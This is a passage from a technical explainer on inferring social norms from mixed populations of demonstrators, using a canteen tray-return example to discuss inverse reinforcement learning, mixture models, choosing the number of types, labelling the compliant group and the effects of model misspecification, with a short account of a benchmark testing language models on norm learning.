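The real data came from 79 white storks on their autumn migrations, some tracked for several years. Zhu and colleagues divided the migration corridor into 7,893 squares and recorded each bird's position once a day. The best-scoring model had four rewards and three temperatures. Two rewards favoured flying south-west, one favoured staying in the north, and one led birds further south. A model with three rewards and three temperatures scored almost as well, so the fourth reward is uncertain. Models with a single temperature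 did much worse, whatever the number of rewards.

For this model, a record of 189,431 daily moves would be long enough for the theorem to apply, but the average record had 74. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the classes can be identified from data like these. It also requires all twelve combinations to occur, and three were practically empty.

Unexpectedly, birds with higher temperatures tended to fly further ahead of the others. Earlier research on storks had found that the birds in front circle irregularly as they search for rising air, and that followers use these movements to find it. The apparent randomness may therefore have been exploration. Similarly, a diner who wanders with her tray because she can't find the rack would get a high temperature even though she isn't careless.

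TRAIL-IRL has other limits for learning norms. It gives each trajectory a single reward and temperature, so it can't describe a diner who is careful on Monday and distracted on Friday if the modeller joins her meals into one record. The modeller must also supply a model of the environment, which for the storks meant estimating from the same data where each move was likely to lead. The stork application also involves no norm, so it can't test whether the method separates selfishness from carelessness in people.

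### When the learner knows who is who

TRAIL-IRL doesn't use the identity of the demonstrator. If the learner can recognize people, it can estimate how reliable each person is instead of sorting them into classes. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, do this with a method called ILEED. It assumes that there is one best way to act, and that a demonstrator takes an action with probability

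expertise × P(action | best policy) + (1 − expertise) / number of actions.

When there are two actions to choose from, a diner with an expertise of 0.8 does the right thing 90% of the time, and one with an expertise of zero does so half the time. The method estimates the best policy and each person's expertise together. It can also let expertise vary by situation, since someone may be good at washing dishes and bad at vacuuming.

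Beliaev and colleagues tested ILEED in a simulated room with moving obstacles. When only one of ten demonstrators was competent and the others acted almost entirely at random, ILEED earned an average reward of 0.91, compared with 0.18 for standard imitation, which treats all demonstrations alike. When all ten were competent, ILEED still earned more than standard imitation, 0.94 compared with 0.63, so part of its gain didn't come from telling demonstrators apart.

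The gains were smaller with human data. Six operators of varying skill controlled a robot arm to place a nut on a rod. Averaged over different selections of operators, ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time and the best other method 61.6%. With the data from all six, both succeeded 78.0% of the time. ILEED also ranked five groups of chess players correctly by strength without access to their ratings.

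ILEED handles carelessness well but can't represent selfishness. Its expertise score can't fall below zero, so it can't describe a diner who does the wrong thing 90% of the time. If most diners are compliant, the method will assign selfish ones zero expertise and largely ignore them. If 70% are selfish, it will treat leaving trays on the table as expert behavior and assign compliant diners zero expertise.

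*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) introduces IRLEED, a method that gives each demonstrator a precision and a bias. Precision is the inverse of temperature, and bias is the difference between that person's reward and a reward that everyone shares. A careless diner has low precision, while a selfish diner has a bias that cancels the penalty for breaking the norm. When the method updates the shared reward, it gives more weight to precise demonstrators.

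In simulated grids, IRLEED's policies did 30.3% better on average than ordinary IRL, with the largest gains when demonstrators were precise but biased. In a moon-landing game with three imprecise and biased demonstrators, its reward was 1.34 times that of the best demonstrator, compared with 0.84 times for ILEED. Adding recordings of human players to simulated demonstrations of two Atari games also helped. But the recordings differed from the simulations in colour and timing, so the experiment partly tested how well IRLEED handles mismatched data.

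The simulated biases were random and differed from one demonstrator to the next, so they tended to cancel out. Selfish diners are all biased in the same direction. Beliaev and Pedarsani note that nothing in the basic method prevents it from learning an empty shared reward and putting everything into the biases, so they penalize large biases. This pulls the shared reward towards the average. Suppose two thirds of diners prefer returning their trays by 2 and one third prefer leaving them by 1, all with the same precision. The squared biases are smallest if the shared preference for returning is

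2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 1 = 1,

which is half the strength of any compliant diner's preference. If only 30% of diners were compliant, it would be −0.1, and the learner would leave its tray. Beliaev and Pedarsani give no guarantee that IRLEED recovers a better reward than ordinary IRL. For a norm, individual estimates are most useful if the modeller then looks for groups among them.

### Carelessness with a pattern

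Temperature describes random mistakes, but careless people often err towards one particular action. The forgetful diner returns only 20% of her trays at the rack by the exit, where returning is in her interest. No temperature can produce this rate, because raising the temperature lowers her return rate there towards 50% but never below it. A model with only rewards and temperatures could explain her behaviour only by assigning her a dislike of returning trays, even when doing so has no downside for her.

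*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) argues that people systematically deviate from their best choices. It models people moving around a small grid who may have false beliefs and overvalue immediate rewards, and it infers both together with their preferences. A few actions often fit several explanations, so allowing for these errors makes the preferences harder to identify.

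Simulations suggest that misjudging how a person is irrational can cause large errors in inferring what she wants. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares learners that know how a simulated person is irrational with learners that assume her mistakes are random. Wrongly assuming random mistakes affected the learners' accuracy far more than which kind of irrationality the person had. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because she can't see a better one further away. A learner that assumes random mistakes concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good.

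Fitting the temperature to each person only sometimes corrects this. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that fitting it improved the rewards inferred for short-sighted simulated people, but not for over-optimistic ones.

Forgetting is easy to add to the canteen model. The modeller can give each diner a probability of remembering her tray, and apply the choice rule only when she remembers:

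P(return) = P(remember) × P(return | choice rule).

If a compliant diner remembers one tray in five and returns every tray she remembers, she returns 20% whether the rack is by the exit or far away. An equally forgetful selfish diner returns 20% when the rack is by the exit and almost none when it is far away. The learner can use this difference to tell them apart and count the forgetful compliant diner as evidence for the norm.

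Haste needs a different correction, because the newcomer can't tell a hurried diner from a selfish one by watching meals by the exit. The newcomer needs to see whether the diner uses the far rack on a day when she has time.

A reminder can help tell careless people from selfish ones without months of observation. If somebody says "your tray" as a diner stands up, a forgetful diner who accepts the norm will probably take it to the far rack, whereas a selfish one probably won't. A diner who didn't know the norm may also return her tray, but she should keep doing so afterwards, while the forgetful diner will need reminding again.

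*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses a similar idea to teach robots. The robot asks a person to give more demonstrations while paying attention to features the earlier ones neglected. It assumes that the person's goals haven't changed, but it gives each feature its own precision, which is high for the features it just asked the person to watch. Likewise, a newcomer who reminds diners about their trays should assume a higher probability of remembering at those meals and keep the old one for meals without a reminder. Otherwise, the reminders will make forgetful people look as if they had started to care about the norm.

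## Choosing the number of types and finding the compliant one

So far, the modeller has mostly decided in advance how many types to fit and which one follows the norm. A newcomer to a canteen knows neither. Fitting one type too many often does little harm, but mistaking the selfish type for the compliant one can teach the newcomer the opposite of the norm.

### Scoring different numbers of types

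Adding a type never worsens the best possible fit, so the likelihood alone can't show when to stop. The *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC) adds a penalty for each unknown in the model:

BIC = number of unknowns × ln(number of diners) − 2 × log-likelihood.

Lower scores are better. The penalty is there because a model with more unknowns can fit more possible records, so on average it gives each one a lower probability. These are the scores for the ten diners from the section on expectation-maximization.

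| Types | Unknowns | Log-likelihood | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −32.67 | 67.6 |
| 2 | 3 | −24.03 | 55.0 |
| 3 | 5 | −23.45 at most | 58.4 at least |

The log-likelihood in the last row, −23.45, is the highest any model could reach, because it comes from predicting exactly how often each record occurred. A third type therefore couldn't improve the fit enough to justify two more unknowns, so BIC selects two types.

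There may still be more than two types. Suppose the ten diners come from the canteen with 60% compliant, 30% selfish and 10% careless people. With five costly meals per diner, two types fit the data almost as well as three, so BIC will tend to select two until the newcomer has watched about 1,900 diners. With ten costly meals per diner, about 80 diners are enough.

BIC is also less reliable for mixtures than for simpler models. Its derivation assumes that enough data will determine every parameter, but if the model includes an extra type that nobody belongs to, no amount of data can determine that type's return rate. Zhu and colleagues' penalized score usually found the right number of classes, but only in tests on simulated data that matched their model.

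*Held-out likelihood* is the probability that a fitted model gives to data that weren't used to fit it. The newcomer could divide the diners into five groups and, for each candidate number of types, fit the model to four groups, calculate the log-likelihood of the fifth, and repeat this until each group has been left out once. The newcomer would then choose the number of types with the highest total log-likelihood.

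The data to leave out depend on what the newcomer wants to predict. Leaving out some of each diner's meals tests predictions about diners already in the data. Testing predictions about new diners requires leaving out whole diners, and testing whether the types carry over to another canteen requires leaving out a whole canteen.

Small but important types hardly affect this score. Over 100 new diners with five costly meals each, the true three-type model beats the best two-type model by only about 0.4 in log-likelihood, and chance variation is about twice as large. A model can therefore predict well even if it leaves out the careless type.

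### Letting the model add types

A *Dirichlet-process mixture* allows infinitely many types, so the number doesn't have to be fixed in advance. Any finite set of diners will show only a few of them. A diner's prior probability of joining each existing group is proportional to the group's size, and her prior probability of starting a new group is proportional to a number α. If the other nine diners are in groups of six and three and α is 1, these probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%. The model then uses Bayes' rule to update them based on her behaviour.

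Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, combined this idea with IRL. Their method learns rewards in general and not norms. Each group has a reward function, and the algorithm samples groups and rewards as follows:

1. Start with some grouping of the trajectories and a reward function for each group.
2. For each trajectory, propose a group at random with the probabilities above. If it is a new group, draw a reward function for it from the prior.
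3. Accept or reject the move by the MCMC rule described earlier, comparing how well the old and the proposed reward function explain the trajectory.
4. Shift each group's reward function slightly in a direction that improves the fit, with some random noise, then accept or reject the change by a similar rule.
5. Repeat many times. The share of samples with three groups approximates the probability that the data contain three groups.

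In one test, three simulated motorists drove on a three-lane road. One drove fast in the left lane and avoided collisions, another did the same in the right lane, and the third drove slowly into other cars. From three recordings of each motorist, the method found 3.1 to 3.3 groups on average, depending on the prior for the rewards.

Choi and Kim compared this with the EM method of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues. When they limited EM to three groups, the correct number, it used only 2.2 on average, and acting on its learned rewards lost about 13 times as much value. EM did better with a limit of six, and it then used 3.1 groups. It had been settling on poor solutions, and the extra groups apparently helped it avoid them.

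The estimated number of types was less accurate when four people each played a Mario video game three times. Choi and Kim's method found five groups. It split the games of a player who liked killing enemies between two groups, and put one of a coin collector's games with those of an expert who killed enemies and collected coins. The groups still matched the playing styles fairly well, but if the games had been diners, the newcomer would have found one type too many and put one person in the wrong type.

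The method can also detect when a new demonstrator fits none of the existing groups. But it has only one temperature, so it would probably need extra groups for careless diners.

The model's expected number of groups also grows with the number of diners. With α fixed at 1, the expected number before any behaviour is observed is 2.9 for ten diners, 5.2 for 100 and 7.5 for 1,000. Miller and Harrison (2015), in *Mixture Models with a Prior on the Number of Components*, show that such models tend to add tiny extra groups, even with 250 observations from three types. They recommend considering a finite mixture with a prior on the number of types, which favours groups of more similar size. *CliPS* (2026) cites later research in which Dirichlet-process mixtures estimate the number of types correctly with unlimited data if the modeller also puts a prior on α.

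A sample can miss a rare type altogether, so *Bayesian Finite Mixture Models* (2024) distinguishes components, which belong to the model, from clusters, which have members in the data.

### When the number keeps rising

A prior on the number of types leads to the right number only if the model correctly describes the behaviour within each type. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite Mixture Models Do Not Reliably Learn the Number of Components*, prove that if this description is even slightly wrong, the posterior probability of any particular finite number of types goes to zero as the data grow. The estimated number of types therefore keeps increasing with more data instead of settling on one value.

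Suppose a model describes each type by a bell curve, but the true curves are slightly skewed. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on mixtures ever closer to the true distribution. No finite number of bell curves matches that distribution exactly, and adding curves can bring the mixture closer, so the estimated number of types keeps growing even if only three exist.

The theorem has several conditions:

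- No finite mixture of the assumed components matches the true distribution exactly.
- Some such mixtures come as close to it as one likes, and the prior gives them enough weight.
- A small change in a component's parameters changes its distribution only slightly.
- Different sets of components and shares always produce different mixtures.
- If a component's parameters become ever more extreme, its distribution either spreads out without limit or shrinks towards a set of zero volume, such as a single point.

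Normal distributions with unknown means and variances meet the conditions on components. Setting a maximum number of types doesn't solve the problem, because the posterior then typically concentrates on the maximum.

In simulations, replacing 1% of the data from two bell curves with data from a distribution with a different shape made the estimated number of types rise. Cai and colleagues found the same pattern in gene activity measurements from 3,008 mouse brain cells. With 100 cells, the estimate matched the known number of cell types, but it kept rising as they added cells. The estimate also rose with the amount of data for 203 samples of human lung tissue. The researchers used a simple model to illustrate the problem, so a better one might have given a more accurate estimate.

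The theorem doesn't apply directly to a newcomer who only counts returned trays over a fixed number of meals. Over five meals, a mixture of three return rates can exactly reproduce the results of any other mixture, so the counts never require a fourth rate. But the theorem can apply to a robot that measures walking speed or the time people take to leave their tables.

Something similar can happen with trays as the newcomer watches longer. If compliant diners' return rates vary smoothly between 80% and 100%, no small number of types is exactly right. With 21 meals per diner and enough diners, the newcomer could distinguish up to 11 types. Many of these would be finer and finer divisions of the compliant group.

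### How much the wrong number matters

Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components*, asked how serious these problems are with realistic amounts of data. They reanalysed the mouse cells using ten genes instead of 558. Biologists had identified seven cell types. A model that allowed measurements within a group to be correlated most often found eight groups. A model that ruled out such correlations found 16 with a prior on the number of groups, and 18 with a Dirichlet process. Describing the groups wrongly therefore changed the number found much more than the choice of prior did.

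The extra groups were mostly subdivisions of the groups that the better model found. In simulated data with four true groups, the wrong model used four components to approximate the one group it couldn't describe, for a total of seven components. Chaumeny and colleagues conclude that the results are often still interpretable. But they tested only models that were too simple, not models of an entirely different kind.

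Getting the number of groups almost right doesn't guarantee that the groups themselves are right. The model with eight groups scored about 0.38 for agreement with the known cell types, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The models with 16 and 18 groups scored only slightly lower, at about 0.34. In a simulation in *Bayesian Learning of Clinically Meaningful Sepsis Phenotypes in Northern Tanzania* (2024), two standard clustering methods completely failed to recover three groups even though they were given the correct number.

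Statisticians have proposed several remedies, such as merging similar components after fitting the model. *Consistency of Graphical Model-based Clustering* (2024) mentions another, Miller and Dunson's power posterior, which gives the data less weight. With a weight of one fifth, 1,000 diners would count as 200, so small departures from the assumed behaviour would be less likely to produce new types. The modeller still has to decide which departures are small enough to ignore.

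### Choosing a number for a purpose

The newcomer wants to know what to do with a tray, so an extra type matters only if it changes the answer. The newcomer could choose the number of types like this:

1. Fit models with one to six types, each from many starting points. Use BIC and held-out likelihood to rule out numbers that fit clearly worse.
2. Repeat the fits with a quarter of the diners, half of them and all of them. If the preferred number keeps rising while the large groups keep the same return rates, the new groups are probably subdivisions.
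3. Look at what each added type does. Splitting compliant diners into groups that return 88% and 92% of their trays changes nothing for the newcomer. Splitting the selfish group into people who never return trays and people who do so whenever reminded would change the estimate of how many accept the norm.
4. Compare the estimated penalty for leaving a tray across all the numbers that remain. If it is about the same with three, four and five types, use three. If it changes sign, collect more data before choosing.

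The newcomer can then claim that three types are enough to predict how these diners behave and to estimate the norm, but not that the canteen contains exactly three kinds of people.

### Which group shows the norm

Suppose that diners in another canteen leave 70% of their trays when the rack is far away. The newcomer fits two types to a large number of costly meals. A quarter of diners return 90% of their trays and the other three quarters return 10%, which gives an overall return rate of

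0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30.

The norm might be to return trays, which the minority does and the majority doesn't. Or the norm might be to leave trays for the cleaners, and the minority ignores it because they like a tidy table. The second reading has some support, since more than a third of respondents in one Singaporean survey were certain that returning trays was the cleaners' job. There might also be no norm, and the two groups may just have different tastes.

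As with the ten diners earlier, all of these readings have the same likelihood, and watching more meals of the same kind won't change that. The newcomer needs other information to label the groups.

### Predicting what selfish people would do

The newcomer can predict how a selfish person would behave and look for a group that matches. With w set to zero, the canteen's choice rule predicts that a diner will return about 10% of trays to the far rack and 90% to the rack by the exit. The majority matches this prediction at the far rack. If it also matches at the rack by the exit, the newcomer has good reason to call it selfish. The minority makes an effort that the selfish prediction can't explain, so it is a candidate for the compliant group.

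The newcomer should write down the prediction before looking at the results. Otherwise, they could easily decide afterwards that the minority enjoys walking and the majority makes a sacrifice by putting up with dirty tables.

This label fails if the norm coincides with self-interest. Suppose the canteen asks diners to leave their trays on the table so that the cleaners can sort the food waste. Selfish and compliant diners both leave their trays, so they form a single group. The smaller group that returns trays could be visitors from places where that is the norm. The newcomer would then classify the locals as selfish and learn the visitors' habit as the local norm.

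To check for this, the newcomer could look for meals when leaving the tray is inconvenient, for example because somebody is waiting for the table. People who still leave their trays then may be following a norm. The prediction also can't distinguish compliant diners from altruists, who accept the same inconvenience.

### Demonstrators known to comply

The newcomer may know a few people who follow the local norms, such as a regular recommended by a trusted colleague. In EM, the modeller fixes such a person's responsibility for the compliant type at 1 and estimates everybody else's as usual. If the regular returns four trays out of five to the far rack, her record is 9³ = 729 times as probable in the group that returns 90% of its trays as in the group that returns 10%. The newcomer can therefore tell which group is compliant after watching her for a few meals.

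A label based on one recommendation is only as reliable as that recommendation. If there is a 20% chance that the regular belongs to the other group, her behaviour can never raise the odds for the correct label above 4 to 1, however many meals the newcomer watches. Three such people who behave alike would raise the odds to 64 to 1 if the recommendations were independent. If all three came from one colleague who was mistaken about the norm, two of them would add nothing.

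The recommended people may also be unrepresentative. A canteen employee might return her tray because it is part of her job, and a regular might behave unusually well because she knows she is setting an example. Someone who follows most norms may still break this one.

### Sanctions from other diners

If people scold diners who leave their trays, the group that leaves them is probably not the compliant one. The newcomer can add these reactions to the model with the sanction likelihood described earlier, which assumes that unrelated punishments are equally likely whatever a diner does.

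Malicious punishment breaks this assumption. Suppose diners object to 5% of abandoned trays, while a few regulars mock 10% of the people who return theirs. If diners leave 700 trays and return 300 over 1,000 meals when returning one is inconvenient, the newcomer would see 35 objections to leaving a tray and 30 cases of mockery for returning one. The counts are similar, but returning a tray is twice as likely to draw a hostile reaction, so a learner that relied on these rates would conclude that returning trays was the violation.

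Recording who reacts can help. If 30 people made the 35 objections but three people did all the mocking, the objections are better evidence of a shared norm than the mocking is. This doesn't always work, because a real norm may also have only a few regular enforcers.

### What language models learn from sanctions

NormGym, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, simulates communities of six to ten agents in settings such as a café or a post office. One of the scripted agents at a time ignores the norm and the others follow it. Sanctions are far more reliable than in a real canteen, because a red X appears immediately after every violation and never marks anything else. The newcomer loses twice as much from a violation as it gains from reaching a goal, so it has no incentive to break a norm it understands.

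The 50 norms concern where agents may go, how or when they may move, how they queue, and how they share seats and space. Claude Opus 5, the most successful model, succeeded almost as often on unfamiliar layouts (51.3%) as on the familiar one (55.3%). On the familiar layout, it succeeded in 69.4% of episodes when the norm restricted where agents could go, but in only 30.3% when the norm governed how they shared seats and space. The model reached 95.7% of its goals on that layout, so poor navigation wasn't the main reason it failed.

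Li and colleagues report 88.0% for people, counting only the best result for each norm. Fifty participants attempted two norms each from a set of 25, so each norm had about four attempts. The result shows that people can solve the tasks, but it doesn't measure how well a typical person does.

The models made little use of other agents' violations, even though the marks showed them exactly which actions the community objected to. The stronger models' statements of the norm became more accurate over the first 50 steps and then largely stopped improving, although the models kept breaking the norm and being sanctioned.

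The models also stated rules that didn't exist. Li and colleagues split each model's final statement into separate rules and found that 43% of those from Opus 5 were unfounded additions. In one case, the model correctly described a queue that bent to the left, then added an exit route and several forbidden areas.

However, the models weren't simply copying what most agents did. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as leaving by the same door. The model still scored 100% on six of the eight norms and never mistook the habit for the norm.

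NormGym shows that accurate sanctions aren't enough if the learner uses them poorly. It doesn't test mixture models, since none of its systems had to estimate hidden types or their shares.

### The size of the group

Treating the largest group as the compliant one gives the wrong answer wherever most people break the norm. Following the majority has the same weakness.

A prior on the type shares can have the same effect without the modeller noticing. Suppose the newcomer borrows the earlier prior of six imaginary compliant diners and three selfish ones, then watches 100 diners who clearly fall into groups of 75 and 25. The prior favours calling the larger group compliant by

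(80 × 79 × 78) / (30 × 29 × 28) = 20 to 1.

The nine imaginary diners hardly affect the estimated size of each group, but they strongly affect the labels. A modeller who doesn't want group size to determine the labels should use a prior that treats the two types alike.

The "largest" type can also mean the one with the most people or the one with the most acts. Suppose 40 regulars eat in the canteen five times a week and always leave their trays, while 60 other people come once a week and always return theirs. Most people return their trays, but 200 of the 260 trays are left on the tables. A model that gives each person a permanent type would make the returning type the largest, while a model that draws a new type at every meal would make the leaving type the largest.

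People seem to be influenced more by the number of acts than by the number of people doing them. In *Learning Norms from Repeated Observations*, Woiczyk, Hosseini and Le Mens ran four online experiments with 2,104 participants. In one, participants watched people repeatedly arrive at work. They tended to mistake the most common arrival time for the majority's arrival time, then followed it themselves. In another experiment, on greetings in a foreign country, participants were better at identifying the majority's behaviour when the presentation made it more obvious.

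In the last experiment, participants tended to copy the greetings of people of their own gender, whether or not those people were in the majority. Group size can also mislead when different norms apply to different people. The newcomer needs to know which group's norm applies to them, and it may not be the largest group's.

### Combining the labels

The newcomer can combine several labels by multiplying their odds, as long as they don't share the same source of error. Suppose the prediction of selfish behaviour favours calling the minority compliant by 9 to 1, after allowing for the chance that the norm coincides with self-interest. A recommended regular who returns her trays adds odds of 4 to 1, and a reprimand for an abandoned tray adds 5 to 1. The prior on the shares points the other way by 20 to 1. The combined odds are

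(9 × 4 × 5) / 20 = 9 to 1

in favour of a norm of returning trays. Without the prediction of selfish behaviour, they would be even.

The newcomer can find out which assumption matters most by recalculating the odds, leaving out one label at a time. If the answer depends on assuming that people dislike the walk, the newcomer can check whether they avoid it when fetching their own cutlery.

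## What happens to the learned norm when the assumed types are wrong

In the calculations so far, we mostly assumed that some setting of the model's parameters matches how diners behave. Real diners never match the assumed types exactly, so no setting matches the process that produced the data. Statisticians call this misspecification.

Halbert White proved in 1982 that, under fairly general conditions, the maximum-likelihood estimate from a misspecified model converges to whichever of the assumed models is closest to the truth, so more data doesn't solve the problem. Distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same average gain in log-odds that determined how many meals it takes to tell two types apart. Kleijn and van der Vaart later proved a Bayesian counterpart, in which the posterior concentrates around the same closest model and keeps narrowing as data come in, just as it would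 if that model were right.

Suppose a learner watches 100 diners in the original canteen for 20 costly meals each and assumes that they all return trays at the same rate. It estimates that rate at about 62%, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. Because diners differ, the true standard error is about 3.7 points. White also gave a formula that corrects the standard error, but the estimate is still a return rate that no diner has.

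For a norm learner, the damage depends on whether the closest wrong model still contains the right norm.

### Wrong shares

Suppose diners in the ten-route canteen ignore the norm at 30% of meals, but the learner assumes they do so at 1%. Four of the ten equally likely routes bypass the rack, so diners who ignore the norm bypass it 40% of the time, and 12% of all routes taken are violations.

Under the learner's assumption, a respectful route multiplies the odds of the norm by 1.66 and a violation multiplies them by 0.01. The learner needs about nine respectful routes to offset one violation, but it sees only about seven for each. The average change in the log-odds is

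0.88 × ln 1.66 + 0.12 × ln 0.01 = −0.11

per observation. After 100 observations, the learner has typically divided the odds of a real norm by about 40,000. With the correct share of 30%, the factors are 1.47 and 0.3, and the log-odds rise by 0.19 per observation.

In White's terms, both hypotheses are wrong, but "no norm" is closer to the truth, at a distance of 0.19, than "a norm that diners ignore 1% of the time", at 0.30. The learner may still correctly favour the norm at first. There is a 53% chance that the first five routes are all respectful, which would multiply the odds of the norm by more than 12. The method could therefore appear to work in a short trial.

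| Share of meals at which the learner assumes diners ignore the norm | Change in log-odds per observation, norm exists and diners ignore it at 30% of meals | Change in log-odds per observation, no norm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.11 | −1.54 |
| 10% | +0.14 | −0.64 |
| 30% | +0.19 | −0.25 |
| 60% | +0.15 | −0.06 |

Most of these errors are harmless in the long run. A learner that assumes 10% still accepts the norm, only a little more slowly. Even assuming 1% gives the right answer as long as diners actually ignore the norm at fewer than about 25% of meals. Assuming too many violations mainly slows learning, so it is safer for a modeller who has to guess to guess high. At 60%, the learner needs about 74 observations to reach 99 to 1 against a norm that doesn't exist, compared with about 18 at 30%.

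### A missing type

Suppose a modeller fits only two types to the diners at the far rack, but there are three. Compliant diners make up 50% and return 95% of their trays, while selfish diners make up 30% and return 10%. The other 20% are conditional cooperators, who comply when enough others do, and in this canteen they return 60%.

With long records for each diner, the best two-type fit puts the conditional diners with the compliant ones. The merged group makes up 70% of diners, and its return rate is

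(0.5 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6) / 0.7 = 0.85.

The 85% figure would have a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points if we watched 1,000 diners for 20 meals each, even though no diner in the group returns close to 85% of their trays.

The learner still has the right norm if it concludes that diners ought to return their trays. But if it copies the merged group's behaviour, it leaves 15% of its trays on the table, three times as many as a compliant diner. The learner also underestimates the penalty for leaving a tray. With a temperature of 1 and no trembles, it estimates w as 3.9 instead of 5.1.

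EM can also stop at a different solution, in which the conditional diners are grouped with the selfish ones. The compliant group then has the correct share and return rate, and the other half of the diners appear to return 30%. This solution describes compliant people better, but its log-likelihood is about 0.011 lower per meal, so a modeller who keeps the best-fitting restart would discard it.

### A false exception

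Violations sometimes cluster in one situation for reasons unrelated to the norm. Suppose many of the original canteen's diners have a meeting straight after lunch on Fridays. Everybody still thinks trays should go back, but on Fridays compliant diners return only 40% of their trays to the far rack instead of 90%, and the overall return rate falls from 62% to 32%.

The learner compares two rules, "return your tray" and "return your tray, except on Fridays". It knows how the types behave but doesn't know about the meeting. Without an exception, it expects diners to return 62% of trays on a Friday. With one, compliant diners would choose as selfish people do, and it expects 14%. Each Friday tray changes the log-odds of the exception by an average of

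0.32 × ln(0.14 / 0.62) + 0.68 × ln(0.86 / 0.38) = +0.08.

Starting from even odds, the learner reaches 99 to 1 in favour of the exception after about 58 Friday meals. A prior against complicated rules only delays this. If the prior makes the exception 20 times less likely than the plain rule, the learner needs about 38 more meals.

The missed payments in the river-cleaning simulation misled a Bayesian learner in a similar way. Recording who has a meeting lets the modeller allow for haste. Diners without a meeting are especially informative, because they will return their trays on Fridays if haste is the cause and leave them if the norm has a Friday exception. Continued objections to trays abandoned on Fridays also count against an exception.

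### Mistakes about what people can do, know and plan

The assumed types can also misrepresent how people act on what they want. In a 2017 essay on IRL for human values in general, Steinhardt and Evans discuss mistakes about a person's possible actions, information and long-term plans. If a learner treats an impossible action as possible, it may infer that the person avoided it on purpose. If it wrongly assumes she knew a café was closed when she walked there, it may infer that she wanted a walk and not a drink. The same problem arises with a diner who has never noticed the rack behind the pillar.

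The main example is Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. The learner has to infer how much finishing is worth to her compared with the effort. One model assumes that she chooses rationally apart from random noise. A rational person would do the task on the first day or never, so after she had put it off for six days, this model assigned a very high probability to finishing being worth less to her than the effort. A model that allowed for procrastination never assigned this a high probability.

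When Alice then did the task, the rational model fitted all nine days as noise, and its estimate of how much she cared about the task returned roughly to where it had started. A free temperature parameter can let a model treat evidence against it as noise.

Good predictions don't rule out such errors. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes she enjoys boring tasks is right on 99% of days. A model that has the correct goal but makes a few small mistakes about how she pursues it could easily score lower. The first model fails badly only when the situation changes, for example if she finds a shortcut to the goal.

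### How small errors can become large ones

No model of people is perfect, so a norm learner is reliable only if small errors in its model cause only small errors in the norm it learns. Researchers disagree about how well IRL meets this condition. Their results are about learning rewards, not norms, from one kind of demonstrator at a time.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that when actions vary continuously, as with a steering wheel, a slightly wrong model of a person can lead to a badly wrong inferred reward. For any data set and any assumed model, there is a possible true model, as close to the assumed one as desired, for which the squared error in the reward exceeds half of the largest possible. The proof constructs this true model by changing the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data set and almost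 nowhere else, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

They then prove that the expected squared error in the reward is at most

(2 / c) × divergence between true and assumed behaviour,

averaged over the situations the person encounters. The constant c measures how sharply the log-probability of an action curves as the reward changes. The bound requires this curve to bend downwards everywhere (strong log-concavity). Roughly, once a rising reward has made an action less attractive, a further rise mustn't make it more attractive again. The proof also assumes that only one reward fits the data best.

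In their experiments, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the error in the model of the person. Some simulated people crossed a grid in which 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. They underestimated this risk or cared too little about later rewards, but the learner assumed they had neither bias. The researchers also recorded ten people playing a moon-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them, then gave the learner a series of models ranging from near-perfect play to this imitation. The closer the model was to the imitation, the better the learner inferred the landing pad's location. Both settings were easy cases because the learner had only one number to infer.

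Skalse and Abate (2024) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. Rewards are close if they rank all possible policies in nearly the same order, and almost unrelated at a distance of 0.5. Skalse and Abate prove that standard models of choice can't guarantee an error below 0.5 if the learner is even slightly wrong about the discount rate, which is how much less a person values later rewards, or about how actions lead from one situation to the next.

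The cause is reward functions with large terms that cancel out at one discount rate but not at another. Suppose a reward function gives a diner 900 for sitting down and takes away 1,000 one step later when she gets up. At a discount rate of 0.9, she values a reward one step away at 0.9 of its size, so the later loss is worth 900 to her now and cancels the gain. At a rate of 0.91, the loss is worth 910, so sitting down has a net value of −10, which far outweighs a walk worth −1. We therefore can't tell this reward function from a much simpler one by observing behaviour at one discount rate, even though the two lead to very different behaviour at a slightly different rate.

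Hong and colleagues, by contrast, prove that a small error in the discount rate leads to a small error in the reward. Both results can be correct because they rest on different assumptions. Skalse and Abate object that several rewards usually fit the data equally well, that nobody has established how often Hong and colleagues' assumption of strong log-concavity holds, and that two rewards can have similar numbers but rank policies in opposite orders. But their own theorems concern what a method can guarantee across all rewards, including contrived ones, and they acknowledge that restricting the set of rewards might avoid the problem. The modeller would then have to be sure that the restricted set contains the true reward.

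A wrong discount rate does no damage in the canteen model, because the model has few parameters and each meal involves a single choice. It could do damage if a robot inferred rewards from everything people do between the queue and the exit. The reassuring bound doesn't carry over to mixtures either, because it relies on a log-concave likelihood, which has a single peak. When the model is missing a type, its likelihood has at least two peaks, one for each group to which the conditional diners can be assigned.

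### Errors that do little harm

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a learner using the usual choice rule with the wrong temperature still infers a reward that ranks all policies correctly, given unlimited data from one demonstrator. The model underestimates how strong an erratic compliant diner's preferences are, but still infers that she prefers to return her tray. This guarantee doesn't extend to a model that uses one temperature for different people, which can put an erratic compliant diner in the selfish group.

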